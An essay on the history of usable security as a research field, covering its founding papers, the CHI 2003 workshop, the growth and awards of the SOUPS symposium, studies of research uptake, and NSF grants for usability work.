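# How Usable Security Became a Field: Its Symposium, Funding and Industry Teams, and Whether AI Safety Has Equivalents

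## What usable security is and how it began

Usable security is research and design aimed at security measures that people can use correctly while doing something else. It draws on the older fields of computer security and human–computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers and how to design computers to suit them. Its most familiar subjects are passwords, browser warnings and email encryption, but it also covers the tools system administrators use to monitor networks.

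Suppose a customer goes online to pay an electricity bill on the day it is due. The browser checks the company's certificate, a digitally signed file that ties a web address to the encryption key of whoever runs the site. The check fails, and the browser shows a full-screen warning. An attacker on the network may be trying to steal the customer's card number, or an administrator at the electricity company may have forgotten to renew the certificate. The warning can look much the same in both cases, and the customer has never heard of certificates. However good the encryption is, the outcome now depends on which button the customer presses.

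*Why Johnny Can't Encrypt* (Whitten and Tygar, 1999) defines security software as usable if its intended users reliably know which security tasks they have to do, can figure out how to do them, don't make dangerous errors, and are comfortable enough with the interface to keep using it. The general definition of usability, which *Guest Editors' Introduction* (Theofanos and Pfleeger, 2011) takes from an international standard, concerns how effectively, efficiently and satisfactorily particular users reach particular goals. By that measure alone, the best certificate warning for a customer trying to pay a bill is no warning. Whitten and Tygar's definition excludes this because users must also avoid dangerous errors.

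### Why it is harder than ordinary usability

Hardly anyone turns on a computer to manage security. People want to send mail or buy a ticket, and they expect to be protected while they do it. Whitten and Tygar called this the unmotivated user property. Designers cannot count on anyone reading the manual, and people will abandon a security measure that annoys them enough.

Theofanos and Pfleeger describe two cases. Several US police forces were trying out a handheld fingerprint reader that required a user ID, a password and the officer's own fingerprint at login. The keyboard was tiny and asterisks hid what the officers typed. Most of them stopped using the device in the field because they couldn't log in quickly. Usability testing should have caught that. At a UK hospital, the problem was how logging in fit into the work, not the password box itself. Many people shared one machine and each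 login interrupted patient care, so staff often stayed logged in all day. This sped up care, but the hospital lost its record of who had looked at what.

Success in security is also invisible. A customer who clicks through the certificate warning and meets no attacker sees a paid bill, just like a customer on a safe connection. One who does meet an attacker may see the same thing until the card statement arrives. People learn a word processor by trying things and watching what happens, but security decisions often have no visible result to learn from. Designers have a similar problem. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, pointed out that preventing all unauthorised use is a negative requirement, because proving that a system meets it would require showing that its designers had anticipated every possible threat.

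Security software also has to account for attackers who exploit users' confusion. A spreadsheet menu that confuses one user in twenty is decent, but if security software confuses one in twenty, an attacker can look for those users or deliberately cause the confusion. In *Humans in the Loop*, Smith (2003) noted that a malicious web server could imitate the signs of a secure connection in many browsers of the time. He also passed on an observation by Ka-Ping Yee, a graduate student at Berkeley, that the Melissa and Love Letter viruses didn't exploit a software error, but relied on the difference between what the software did, as designed, and what its users expected it to do.

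These properties make security hard to test as well as to design. If an experimenter asks a participant to encrypt a message, the experimenter can't learn whether the participant would have thought to encrypt it. Whitten and Tygar added that participants need a secret they care about, so they had theirs play political campaign volunteers who needed to protect a candidate's itinerary.

### Four papers in 24 years

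Saltzer and Schroeder offered eight design principles for protecting each user's information from other users on shared computers. The last, psychological acceptability, said that designers should make the interface easy enough that users "routinely and automatically apply the protection mechanisms correctly". They reasoned that people make mistakes when they have to translate their own picture of what they want protected into a very different specification language. The principle took up one short paragraph, with no method for achieving it and no test of whether a system had done so.

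It had little effect for two decades. In *User-Centered Security*, Zurko and Simon (1996) observed that other principles from the same list had become standards, including least privilege, the rule that a program should run with the fewest rights it needs. But they could find only two studies published since 1985 that applied usability methods to a secure system. Mosteller and Ballas logged users' error messages and found that the pattern of errors did not change with experience. Clare-Marie Karat's group used mock-ups and repeated tests to bring a security application up to the usability target they had set for it.

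Zurko and Simon attributed much of the neglect to the military roots of computer security. Armed forces select and train people to follow procedures however onerous, so the designers of early systems felt little pressure to make them pleasant to use. Zurko and Simon introduced the term user-centered security for work that has usability as a primary motivation or goal, and described three approaches to it: applying usability testing to secure systems, adding security to software that people already find usable, and designing from users' needs from the start. They expected most from the last approach, but their own prototype showed how difficult it is. It let people write access rules through ordinary web forms. The rules were flexible, but which ones applied to a document depended on its location in the system's directory tree. No screen gave an overview, so it was hard for users to know what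 a new rule would do.

*Users Are Not the Enemy* (Adams and Sasse, 1999) challenged the belief that people break password rules because they are careless. Adams and Sasse collected 139 questionnaires, about half of them from one technology company, and interviewed 30 people there and at a construction firm. Half the respondents wrote their passwords down, and the other half left that question blank. According to the interviews, staff who had to change a password every month picked weak ones or kept them on paper, and teams shared passwords because individual ones did not fit the way they worked. Security departments explained little, on the military principle that people should know only what they need to, so users guessed at what was secure. One thought a wife's maiden name would be hard for a stranger to crack. The departments took the resulting behaviour as proof that users were hopeless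 and tightened the rules, which led to more of the same behaviour. Adams and Sasse wrote that their research clearly identified the cause of the problem. That is a strong claim to base on what people at two firms said about themselves, since nobody changed the rules for one group and compared it with another. Still, they had a good deal more evidence than there was for the opposing view.

Whitten and Tygar tested PGP 5.0, an email encryption program with an attractive graphical interface, on twelve experienced email users. In 90 minutes, only a third managed to sign and encrypt a message correctly, and three sent the secret message unencrypted. Whitten and Tygar concluded that ordinary interface standards are not enough for security.

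Whitten and Tygar disagreed here with Zurko and Simon, who had read Karat's result as a sign that secure applications respond to the usual methods as well as other software does. The evidence on either side was thin. Karat's group worked on an application for data entry and inquiry, a more familiar task than managing encryption keys, and the two results may both be right about their own cases. Whitten and Tygar reported very little earlier research, which left them poorly placed to argue the point. The most prominent project they knew was Adage, the successor to Zurko and Simon's prototype. They set it aside because it served expert administrators.

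### How the researchers found one another

Mary Ellen Zurko and Mark Ackerman both spoke at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium in February 1999. Ackerman's talk was *Usability and Security* (1999). Zurko's slides, *User-Centered Security: Oxymoron or Inevitability?* (1999), contrasted the traditional view of information security with a bill of rights for users, written by Karat, which begins with the claim that the user is always right.

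The first formal meeting came four years later at CHI, the main conference on human–computer interaction. Patrick, Long and Flinn (2003) proposed the workshop in *HCI and Security Systems* because earlier research was "scattered in different conferences and journals" and people had trouble sharing it. They wanted both interface and security specialists to attend. In November 2002, Shostack (2002), in *Workshop on HCI and Security at CHI2003*, forwarded the notice to a security mailing list, explaining that CHI would bring plenty of interface specialists but the organisers were short of security people.

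The organisers of CHI 2003's *Workshop on Human-Computer Interaction and Security Systems* accepted fourteen papers and told every participant to read all of them beforehand. Each speaker got five minutes, to leave the rest of the day for discussion. Thirteen people presented on 6 April in Fort Lauderdale. Six came from universities, among them Angela Sasse, Alma Whitten and Yee. Five worked for companies: Lorrie Cranor for AT&T Labs, Dave Wilson for IBM, and the others for the research laboratory PARC, the cash-machine maker NCR and the insurer State Farm. The remaining two came from the Canadian Treasury Board and a US supercomputing centre. Zurko wrote IBM's paper with Wilson but did not present.

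Smith, one of the thirteen, describes their disagreements in his account. Many security people took for granted that a system becomes less secure as it becomes easier to use. Yee insisted that designers could align security and ease of use. Others answered that an employee, an employer and society may want different things from the same system, so making it serve one better can make it serve another worse. Whitten wanted better interfaces, while some participants had found that the underlying technology did not work and needed rethinking. The participants also disagreed about whether formal methods, the mathematical specification of systems, could help at all.

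The *HCI & Security Systems Workshop Summary* ends with three possible next steps: a panel at CHI, a workshop or panel at a security conference, and a special issue of a journal or magazine. At least two of them happened. Andrew Patrick moderated IFCA's *Building Usable Security Systems*, a panel at the 2004 Financial Cryptography conference, and Yee was one of the speakers. In 2005 the *International Journal of Human-Computer Studies* published a special issue on privacy and security. It included *In the Eye of the Beholder* (de Paula, Ding and colleagues, 2005), co-written by Paul Dourish, who had attended the workshop.

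Security people held their own session on usability in the summer of 2003. USENIX's *Call for Papers* for its security symposium that August lists two evenings for "birds-of-a-feather" meetings, which are informal gatherings around a shared interest. Theofanos and Pfleeger include one on the usability of security among the events that formed the field.

A larger workshop followed on 7 and 8 July 2004 at DIMACS, a research centre at Rutgers University. Cranor chaired it, and Patrick and Ackerman were among the organisers. The abstracts (DIMACS, 2004) cover much more than passwords. Roger Dingledine, who worked on anonymity software, argued that ease of use can be a security property. An anonymous message hides among other people's messages, he reasoned, so a faster system with weaker technical settings may protect its users better because it attracts more of them. William Yurcik complained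 that researchers had studied only end users, not administrators, and cited a survey of three internet sites in which operator errors caused 51% of failures. Marc Levine described human rights groups in the Philippines and Kyrgyzstan that had begun to share confidential records because new software made encryption easy.

According to CPS-VO's *Symposium on Usable Privacy and Security (SOUPS 2005)*, the people at Rutgers asked for another event, one that would combine refereed papers with less formal discussion. The first SOUPS took place a year later.

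### More papers or changed products

Follow-on work extends a published finding, tests it again or puts it into a product. A field may be good at producing more papers but poor at changing products, or the reverse.

A result that Sasse took to the CHI workshop illustrates the difference between research and practice. Many organisations locked users out after three failed logins, and each lockout meant a call to the help desk. Sasse reported that where a system enforces strong passwords, allowing ten attempts cut costs substantially without hurting security. Another research group could repeat the measurement at a bank and publish it, but help desk calls would fall only if an IT department raised its limit from three to ten, and no journal would publish that change.

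The technology company that Adams and Sasse studied changed its password practices. It installed a program that tried to crack employees' passwords and advised those whose passwords were cracked. It also decided to give people with many accounts a single login, and its security and human factors groups began designing password mechanisms together. The cost of resetting passwords had prompted the study, so the company already had a reason to act. The PGP findings had no such sponsor. David Wheeler posted them to a mailing list for developers of open-source encryption software the day after Whitten presented them (Wheeler 1999, *PGP User Interface work at CMU*), but a developer still had to rewrite the interface before they could improve the software.

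The three next steps in the CHI summary and the request from Rutgers were all about talking and publishing, which is natural for people who had only just met. The summary also recommends design and review teams that mix security and HCI experts, but its next steps don't include forming one. Companies could act without such a team. Wilson told the workshop that IBM had combined several scattered security screens in Lotus Notes, its email and office software, into one.

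Papers are also much easier to count than fixes to products. Whitten and Tygar expected almost all public research on testing security interfaces to come from researchers, because software developers are not eager to publish the flaws in their own products. A vendor may fix a bad warning without publishing anything about it, so citation counts miss that work. They also don't show whether a finding ever reached users, even when it has hundreds of citations.

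## The symposium and what it produces

The Symposium on Usable Privacy and Security (SOUPS) is the field's main place to publish. Volunteers select about a fifth of the submitted manuscripts, and researchers present the accepted papers over two days each summer. The later history of those papers is the closest thing the field has to a record of its follow-on work.

### The first meeting

Lorrie Cranor, who had moved from AT&T Labs to Carnegie Mellon University, chaired the first SOUPS there from 6 to 8 July 2005. It accepted 10 of 39 submissions, according to the SOUPS (2014) conference page. Mary Ellen Zurko chaired the selection.

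The organisers wanted people in security and people in interface design to learn from each other. *Report on Symposium on Usable Privacy and Security (SOUPS)* (Arshad and Reeder, 2005) describes two tutorials, one on security for people who knew little about it and one on designing and testing interfaces. Eight of the ten papers at the symposium presented a new interface, but only four of those interfaces had clearly been evaluated.

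Simson Garfinkel and Robert Miller had done one of the four. Their add-on for the Outlook Express email program automatically kept track of correspondents' encryption keys and put a coloured border around each message, green if it carried a known correspondent's signature. They gave participants a secret to protect and had simulated attackers try to get it. The add-on helped against some of the attacks, but even under the best conditions only 33% of participants consistently resisted. Rachna Dhamija and J. D. Tygar proposed putting a photograph chosen by the user behind the login box, so that a fake box would look wrong, but they had not yet tested the idea.

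Nathan Good gave a talk on his group's finding that people installing software skip the licence agreement even when it is short and clear, and so miss the notice that they are also installing spyware. He concluded that spending money on better-written agreements would probably be a waste.

A panel on studies in which researchers attack their own participants drew enough interest to need a second session. Filippo Menczer's team at Indiana University had sent students forged emails asking them to log in to an unfamiliar site. About one in seven gave up their password when the email came from a stranger, and almost three in four did when it seemed to come from someone they knew. To get approval from the university's ethics board, the team had to check passwords without storing them and give participants a way to complain anonymously. Attendees pointed out that computer science degrees rarely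 included training in research on people, and Cranor offered to collect guidelines on the SOUPS website.

Arshad and Reeder judged the meeting a success at bringing the community together, but they found three gaps. Speakers measured their designs in such different ways that nobody could compare the designs or tell when a problem was solved. Few security researchers took part, which had also worried the organisers of the CHI workshop in 2002. Most of the work concerned ordinary users, although administrators on one panel explained that they still worked in plain text files because graphical tools could not cope with large clusters of machines.

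Over lunch, Reeder asked a few people how to evaluate SOUPS. They suggested attendance, citations, the quality of submissions, and collaborations that grew out of the meeting. He thought these were the right measures, but all four could rise every year without users seeing better warnings.

### How a paper gets in

Volunteers run SOUPS. An elected steering committee oversees it, and each year's technical chairs choose the reviewers. USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* for the 2023 meeting sets out a schedule of about three months. Authors registered papers by 10 February and submitted them by 16 February. Reviewers rejected the weakest in late March, the remaining authors had a week in April to answer the reviews, and decisions went out on 15 May.

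The 2026 call, which the conference listing site MyHuiban reproduces in *SOUPS 2026* (2026), invites replications, field studies, lessons from deployed features and studies of developers and administrators, so the organisers have taken up some of the complaints of 2005. Reviewers judge a paper on its scientific quality, overall quality and contribution to the field, and authors don't have to show that anyone will use the result. That is normal for an academic venue, but it means the selection process doesn't favour a study that a vendor is waiting for over one that nobody outside the field will read.

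Most authors work at universities. USENIX's *SOUPS 2025 Accepted Papers* (2025) lists thirty papers. Google employees co-wrote two of them, and no other large software company appears. In 2005, two papers in ten had company authors, from IBM and Intel. Companies have also hosted the meeting. The SOUPS archive page, *Symposium On Usable Privacy and Security*, lists Google as host in 2009, Microsoft in 2010 and Facebook in 2014. The invited speaker at the 2010 meeting was Adam Shostack, who had helped to publicise the CHI workshop.

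Paper presentations take up only part of the symposium. According to the timetable in USENIX's *SOUPS 2024 Technical Sessions* (2024), the first day included lunch at mentoring tables, half an hour of very short talks, and a panel on which Cranor, Zurko and Garfinkel looked back over twenty years. The symposium also has posters and workshops. In *SOUPS 2025 Conference Reflections*, Hargreaves (2025), a doctoral student, lists the mentoring programme and the chances to meet people alongside the papers.

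The workshops let a new topic start the way usable security itself did. One at the 2026 meeting covered physical privacy controls. *Making S&P Graspable* (LMU Munich, 2026), by the workshop's organisers, describes work on these controls as strongly fragmented, and the organisers of the CHI 2003 workshop had said much the same about their whole subject. Another workshop, on surveillance, shared submissions with attendees in advance and gave up to five authors five minutes each (*1st Workshop on Surveillance and Usable Privacy (SUP) 2026*, 2026). The CHI 2003 workshop had used nearly the same format.

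### Growth

SOUPS was small for its first nine years and never had more than 67 submissions or 16 papers in a year. The counts through 2013 come from the symposium's 2014 page, those for 2014 to 2018 from MyHuiban, and the most recent ones from the chairs' yearly messages.

| Year | Submitted | Accepted | Rate | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 39 | 10 | 26% | Carnegie Mellon |
| 2010 | 65 | 16 | 25% | Microsoft |
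| 2014 | 80 | 21 | 26% | Facebook |
| 2016 | 79 | 22 | 28% | Denver, with another USENIX conference |
| 2018 | 132 | 28 | 21% | With USENIX Security |
| 2022 | 133 | 37 | 28% | With USENIX Security |
| 2023 | 147 | 33 | 22% | With USENIX Security |
| 2024 | 156 | 33 | 21% | With USENIX Security |
| 2025 | 157 | 30 | 19% | With USENIX Security |

In 2016 SOUPS became an independent body, hosted and administered by USENIX, which runs one of the main computer security conferences. That year it met alongside USENIX's Annual Technical Conference, according to USENIX's *SOUPS 2016* (2016). Since 2018 it has usually met alongside the USENIX Security Symposium. The chairs say in USENIX's *Message from the SOUPS 2025 Program Co-Chairs* (2025) that this move has let the two groups share ideas. It also addressed the 2005 complaint that too few security people attended SOUPS.

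Submissions rose from 51 in 2013 to 93 in 2015, before the symposium was held alongside USENIX Security, so the jump from 98 to 132 in the first year of co-location may partly reflect growth already under way. Accepted papers peaked at 37 in 2022 (USENIX, *Message from the SOUPS 2022 Program Co-Chairs*, 2022) and fell to 30 in 2025, although the symposium received 24 more submissions that year than in 2022.

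In August 2026 SOUPS met on its own in Hannover. The chairs had said the year before that they wanted to make attendance easier for Europeans and others who have trouble travelling to the United States. In 2027 it is due to return to the United States and be held alongside USENIX Security again.

Other meetings serve the same researchers, so an author whose paper SOUPS rejects can submit it elsewhere. USEC is held alongside the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium, where Zurko and Ackerman spoke in 1999. Its European counterpart, EuroUSEC, met in Manchester in September 2025. In *Report on EuroUSEC 2025, Manchester*, Katsini (2025) counts it among the community's key conferences.

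### What counts as impact

SOUPS created an Impact Award in 2014, for its tenth meeting. Every three years, a committee gives the award to a SOUPS paper, five to ten years old, that has had a significant impact on research and practice. USENIX's *SOUPS Impact Award* defines impact as influence on researchers, practitioners or industry, or as social impact. The committee starts with the most-cited papers of the period, excludes the previous winner, and chooses from the rest after an online discussion. The rules allow it to pass over the most-cited paper because citation counts can be inaccurate and are not the only measure of impact.

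Still, a paper has to be highly cited to be considered. The fourteen papers in the 2017 pool had between 114 and 587 citations. The committee would not have discussed a SOUPS paper that led a bank to rewrite its login page if other academics had not cited it.

The first winner was a 2008 paper by Jeff Yan and Ahmad El Ahmad on the usability of CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites ask visitors to type to prove they are human. Serge Egelman, who had written up one of the 2005 tutorials as a student, shared the 2017 award, according to Foresight Institute's *2024 Norm Hardy Prize Press Release* (2024). He had co-written two of the fourteen papers in that year's pool, including the most cited one, on whether people notice and understand the permissions that Android apps request.

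The 2020 award went to Rick Wash for *Folk Models of Home Computer Security*, on home users' informal theories about hackers and viruses. The committee, listed in USENIX's *SOUPS 2020 Impact Award*, came from universities, research institutes and the US Federal Trade Commission, with nobody from a software company. Wash's university announced in MSUToday's *MSU researcher inspires widespread change in computer security* (2020) that the paper had changed how the industry designs security. The university's evidence was that the paper had caught the attention of companies such as Microsoft and Google. The announcement doesn't name a product that either company changed, though the press office may have left one out.

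In 2026 the award went to a 2017 paper by Eric Zeng, Shrirang Mare and Franziska Roesner on the concerns of people who live with smart home devices, as the University of Washington Security Lab reported in *Security Lab at SOUPS!* (2026). USEC now has its own Test of Time Award, which NDSS Symposium's *Symposium on Usable Security and Privacy (USEC) 2026* (2026) describes entirely in terms of influence on research.

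SOUPS also gives a yearly prize, sponsored by an association of privacy professionals, for the paper with the most practical application to privacy. The 2025 prize went to a paper on new procedures for depositing and withdrawing mobile money in Kenya that hide customers' identity details from the agents who handle the cash. In a role play, 32 customers and 15 agents preferred the new procedures to the existing ones. The researchers wrote that problems remained to be solved before the procedures could be deployed, so the judges rewarded a practical idea before it had been shown to work in practice.

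### One study, done three times

In 2015 Iulia Ion, Rob Reeder and Sunny Consolvo published a survey at SOUPS that asked security experts and ordinary users what they did to stay safe online and what they would advise. Its title begins with a participant's remark, "no one can hack my mind". Four years later Karoline Busse and colleagues repeated the survey and found that the two groups still differed, with only minor changes in what experts advised and non-experts did. For the 2025 meeting, Anna-Marie Ortloff and colleagues repeated it again with an updated questionnaire, surveying 990 non-experts and 75 experts and interviewing 35 experts.

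This time, both groups reported notable changes and were starting to adopt new ways of logging in. The experts Ortloff's team interviewed hoped for more usable security and for advice that fits the person and the device.

A regular venue makes this kind of follow-on work easier. The later teams had a published questionnaire to reuse, a call that invites replications, and readers who remembered the original. The 2019 survey also made it possible to tell that the changes came mostly after it. The weakness of all three surveys is that they rely on what people say they do. *I never reuse passwords!*, another paper at the 2025 meeting with Ortloff among its authors, presents a scale for measuring how far people shade their answers about security to look good. If more people now know that they ought to use a password manager, some of the reported change may come from people giving the answer they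 think they should. Surveys of this kind also cannot separate the effect of research from that of the products people were using, which changed a good deal in ten years.

### What became of 129 suggestions

A replication of a well-known survey is an unusually clear case of follow-on work. For an ordinary SOUPS paper, the obvious place to look is the suggestions for future research near the end. *How the Future Works at SOUPS* (Suray, Klemmer and colleagues, 2024) examines whether anyone carried out such suggestions.

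The team took all 27 papers from the 2019 symposium, which were recent enough to be relevant and old enough for others to have had almost five years to respond. The lead researcher read them and marked every passage that proposed work for the research community, finding 129 passages in 26 of the papers. As of December 2023, Google Scholar listed 1,484 citations of the 2019 papers. The team removed duplicates and anything that was not in English, not available or not a publication, which left 978 publications. For each one, the lead researcher read the title, the abstract and the passage with the citation, and read more when in doubt.

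Seven of the 978 had carried out a suggestion and acknowledged its source. Together they covered eight of the 129 suggestions, from five of the papers. For instance, a 2019 study of five ways to log in with a second factor described its participants as too narrow a group and called for a broader one. Agata Kruzikova and colleagues cited that limitation and ran a study on two samples of smartphone users, with ages ranging from 26 to 82 across both.

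The suggestions that researchers took up were mostly modest. The most common type, with 49 examples, named a new topic or goal, and nobody carried out any of them. Of the 24 that asked for a better or extended method, four led to a study, as did three of the 11 that asked for different participants. (A suggestion could be of more than one type.) Repeating a survey with older people is a clear task, but a researcher can't tell what to do from "more research is needed to design optimal systems to induce best behavior."

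Suray and colleagues suspect that vagueness is one reason for the low uptake. They also raise the possibility that authors are vague on purpose, so that nobody beats them to their best ideas. Their own counts give little support to the idea that vagueness lowers uptake. Of the 129 suggestions, they classed 31 as broad or ambiguous, and two of those (6.5%) led to a study, compared with six of the other 98 (6.1%). Eight successes are too few for a firm conclusion, but the percentages don't show that clearer suggestions fared better. In eight of the 129 suggestions, authors promised to do the work themselves, and none of those was carried out.

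The count of seven in 978 shows that researchers rarely work from one another's lists of suggestions, but not that they rarely build on one another's results. Suray and colleagues counted a publication only if it both did what a suggestion proposed and acknowledged the suggestion. This excluded a study that did what a 2019 paper on older adults had proposed without saying so, several studies that used a questionnaire on security attitudes from the 2019 meeting, and six replications. Most often, a citing paper was on the same theme as a suggestion and might or might not have drawn on it. In one case, two teams had simultaneously studied how system administrators handle updates, without knowing of each other.

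The study covers one year of one conference, and it misses any work that didn't cite its source. A master's student did most of the classification, although a second person looked at all the suggestions and the team discussed borderline cases. The study also misses work published after its cut-off. Busse's 2019 replication of the security survey is among the 27 papers, and none of its four suggestions had been carried out when the count closed. Ortloff's team returned to the same survey later, in 2025.

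The team counted only publications, so the study leaves out any influence on products. For example, in 2009 Patrick Gage Kelley, Cranor, Reeder and Joanna Bresee published a SOUPS paper that proposed a "nutrition label" for privacy, a short standard table in place of a long policy. Apple introduced privacy labels for mobile apps in autumn 2020, but citation counts can't show how much the 2009 paper influenced them.

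Apple's privacy labels were very similar to what the field had proposed, but studies found them confusing and hard to read. At the 2024 meeting, a Carnegie Mellon group that included Cranor presented a colour-coded grid. In a test with 200 people, participants answered questions about an app's privacy faster and more accurately with the grid than with Apple's version. In 2025, a group at Pomona College showed which technical terms in the labels people misunderstand. Conferences reward papers on how to fix such problems, but Apple decides whether to adopt the fixes.

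### Whether it should end with the paper

Some of the field's own researchers think it produces too little change beyond published papers. Ten of them organised an afternoon workshop on impact at SOUPS 2026, in Hannover on 23 August. They wrote that projects too often end with a published paper and no follow-through in technology, policy or community programmes. They blamed the time follow-through takes and the skills it requires, which are hard to develop in an academic career. They also said the field has no established methods for tracking what happens to its recommendations. To attend, people had to write about 500 words on the real-world effects of their own work, or the effects they hoped for, and on what stood in the way.

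In 1999, Adams and Sasse described the problems with forced password changes. In a paper in the 2025 programme, Noah Apthorpe and colleagues examined the login rules of 135 American and Canadian colleges and found that outdated expiry rules were still common, against the advice of the US standards agency. The research had long since persuaded the people who write the standard, but the colleges had not caught up, and another study of passwords would not have changed that.

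The workshop's complaint about missing methods is also relevant to Reeder's lunchtime question of 2005. Twenty-one years later, SOUPS can report its submissions and citations exactly but still has no agreed way to assess what its papers changed.

But a conference has a different job from a product team, and it may be doing that job if it leaves researchers better equipped than they would have been alone. Tests of secure messaging support this view. In 1999, Whitten and Tygar gave their participants a secret to protect. Garfinkel and Miller added attackers in a study presented at the first SOUPS in 2005. At the 2024 meeting, Maximilian Häring and colleagues presented a study in which participants played whistleblowers who had to use a journalist's social media accounts to check that they were talking to the real person. In a pilot, the government in the scenario caught three of nine participants.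 After the team improved the interface, it caught one of 18. The experiment showed a design getting better, and most speakers who presented a new interface in 2005 had no comparable test.

The methods have not improved everywhere. Jenny Tang, Lujo Bauer and Nicolas Christin reviewed ten SOUPS meetings from across its twenty years and found 121 papers that used standard significance tests. Of these, 23% had some tests that treated related measurements, such as several answers from one person, as independent, which can make a chance difference look real. In addition, 58% left out information that a reader would need to check a claim. A venue that had spent two decades building good methods should have caught more of this in review, but it did publish the audit, which reviewers can now use.

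SOUPS has also kept people in the field long enough to carry its findings elsewhere. Consolvo shared the best paper prize in 2005 as an Intel researcher, and Reeder edited the report on that meeting. Ten years later both were at Google and published the survey that others later repeated twice. Cranor co-founded a security training company, Wombat, which the security firm Proofpoint later bought, according to her biography in USENIX's *Reflecting on Twenty Years of Usable Privacy and Security*. Kelley, lead author on the privacy label paper, now also works at Google and chaired SOUPS in 2025.

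## Grants and doctoral training

Reeder, Kelley and Egelman all spent several years as doctoral students at Carnegie Mellon, in a lab that got much of its money from the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government agency that funds university research. The NSF set up its first computer security programme in 2001. Two years later it sponsored a conference that made security for ordinary users one of four main goals for computer security as a whole.

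### Four grand challenges

The Computing Research Association, which represents the main university, government and industrial research groups in computing, held the conference at Airlie House in northern Virginia in November 2003. DeMillo and Spafford (2024), who led the organisers, recall in *Grand Challenges in Trustworthy Computing at 20* that 220 people applied with a statement of their vision and the organisers chose 50. Some of the 50 already worked on usability. Sasse and Smith had spoken at the CHI workshop that April, and Scott Flinn had helped propose it. Garfinkel also attended, and Tygar sat on the organising committee.

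The participants wanted goals that nobody could reach by making small improvements to existing systems. They agreed that a grand challenge needed a deadline and a solution that people would recognise when they saw it. The Computing Research Association's *Four Grand Challenges in Trustworthy Computing* (2006) lists the four they chose: to end epidemics of viruses and spam by 2014, to build trustworthy systems for jobs such as elections and medical records, to learn within ten years to measure security risks as well as banks measure financial ones, and to give end users "security they can understand and privacy they can control".

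The challenge about end users fell short of the participants' own standard. It had no deadline, and the report's only test of its success was whether society accepts future technology and users are in control of it. Its chapter is two pages long, half the length of the chapter on epidemics, and the second page is an NSF press release about a new research centre at Berkeley.

In 2023 DeMillo and Spafford invited the 2003 participants back for six weeks of online discussion. Many answered that the community had met none of the challenges. In the journal version of *Grand Challenges in Trustworthy Computing at 20*, the two chairs write that researchers have made some progress on security for end users, but the goal "appears farther away than before". People now own so many kinds of connected device that few understand how to protect them, let alone do so. In 2003 the participants estimated that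 the whole agenda would cost $400–600 million over ten years. The chairs now think even $600 million was far too little for the challenge of epidemic-style attacks alone.

The participants praised a 2023 US government strategy that moved responsibility for security from users to the makers of hardware and software. They had already asked for part of this in 2003, when they wanted new systems to be secure by default, meaning without anyone changing a setting. But the challenge about end users was to give people controls, which they would have to use as well as understand.

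DeMillo and Spafford cannot say exactly how much influence the conference had, but they believe it affected three later reports on national research priorities, including one to the president in 2005. Participants in the conference helped to produce all three, though, and might have written much the same thing if they had not attended.

It is just as hard to tell what the conference changed at the National Science Foundation (NSF). Four NSF officials who attended, Carl Landwehr, Helen Gill, Bhavani Thuraisingham and Taieb Znati, are also named as contacts in the NSF's *Cyber Trust Program Solicitation*, a call for research proposals. Its first deadline was 23 January 2004, nine weeks after the conference ended, so they had probably been planning the call before they arrived. The conference may have stated an agenda that the NSF already shared.

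### What the NSF paid for

Landwehr joined the NSF a few weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to run a new programme called Trusted Computing. In *Looking Backwards (and Forwards)* (Landwehr, Reiter and colleagues, 2022), the transcript of a panel that marked twenty years of this funding, he recalls that about 140 proposals came in. He could fund about 37 of them from a budget of just under $5 million, or roughly $130,000 each.

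The programme then became Cyber Trust, with a broader scope and a budget of $25 million or more. It was later called Trustworthy Computing, and in 2012 it became Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace (SaTC), which brought in about half a dozen of the NSF's research directorates. A search around the time of the panel found more than 1,000 active awards worth nearly $400 million. That total is not directly comparable with the earlier budgets because it adds up awards that run for several years.

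In its Cyber Trust call, the NSF wanted projects to combine technology with the "policy, economic, institutional and usability factors" that often decide whether anyone adopts it, and described designing usable controls for complex systems as an art. Individuals and small groups could ask for up to $175,000 a year, teams for up to $750,000, and large centres for between $1 million and $2 million. Every applicant had to include an education plan, so a grant to study warnings or passwords was also meant to train people.

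The NSF asked larger projects to do more to put their results into practice. Centres had to plan how their results would get into deployed products, and teams were supposed to help engineers use their results, not just publish papers. Individuals and small groups had to describe the benefits they expected but did not need a plan for getting results into products. A researcher with a small grant could therefore meet the requirements by training students and publishing.

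Landwehr's totals cover everything from cryptography to car security and don't separate out usable security. The awards to Carnegie Mellon give some idea of the scale. The table draws on award records from Grantome, a website that lists research grants.

| Subject of the award | Sum | Period |
|---|---|---|
| How people make trust decisions online | $1,712,000 | September 2005 to August 2010 |
| Access control for data stored at home | $1,048,000 | September 2008 to August 2013 |
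| Security warnings and status symbols | $386,665 | September 2008 to August 2012 |
| Doctoral training in usable privacy and security | $2,924,671 | August 2009 to July 2014 |
| Design of warning dialogs | $500,000 | September 2011 to August 2015 |

The five awards total about $6.6 million over ten years. CPS-VO's *Usable Cyber Trust Indicators* and *Usable Security for Digital Home Storage* show that two of them have a Cyber Trust prefix in their formal titles. Those two started in September 2008 and totaled $1.43 million, or about 6% of a $25 million annual budget if the whole sum came from one year. This is a rough estimate of one group's share, not the field's, because other universities also had awards.

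In their proposal for the project on symbols and warnings, the researchers planned to use a model from the study of physical warning labels. The model breaks a person's response into stages, which would help them find where a warning was most likely to fail. They would then redesign the weak warnings and test them again. For the later project on dialogs, they proposed interviews, online experiments, laboratory tests, field studies and studies of the designers who write dialogs. They would measure how often people took the recommended action when there was a real risk, and how often they ignored the advice when there was no risk. The second measure matters because some warnings appear when there is no danger, for example when an electricity company has forgotten to renew a certificate.

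The dialog project's team also promised, as follow-on work, to publish guidelines, example redesigns and a tutorial for people who design security dialogs. Product designers can use these more easily than a paper.

Some of the money went directly to bringing people into the field. CPS-VO's *Student travel grants for Symposium On Usable Privacy and Security 2013* describes an award, also to Carnegie Mellon, that helped American students travel to the SOUPS meeting in Newcastle. The hope was that some would go on to further study and careers in usable security.

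### Carnegie Mellon's training programme

Cranor came to Carnegie Mellon in December 2003, according to her university biography, a month after the Airlie House conference. She is not on the list of attendees, but her lab took up the challenge about end users. *Teaching Usable Privacy and Security*, the lab's guide for instructors, quoted the challenge and said that meeting it would require researchers educated in both usability and security.

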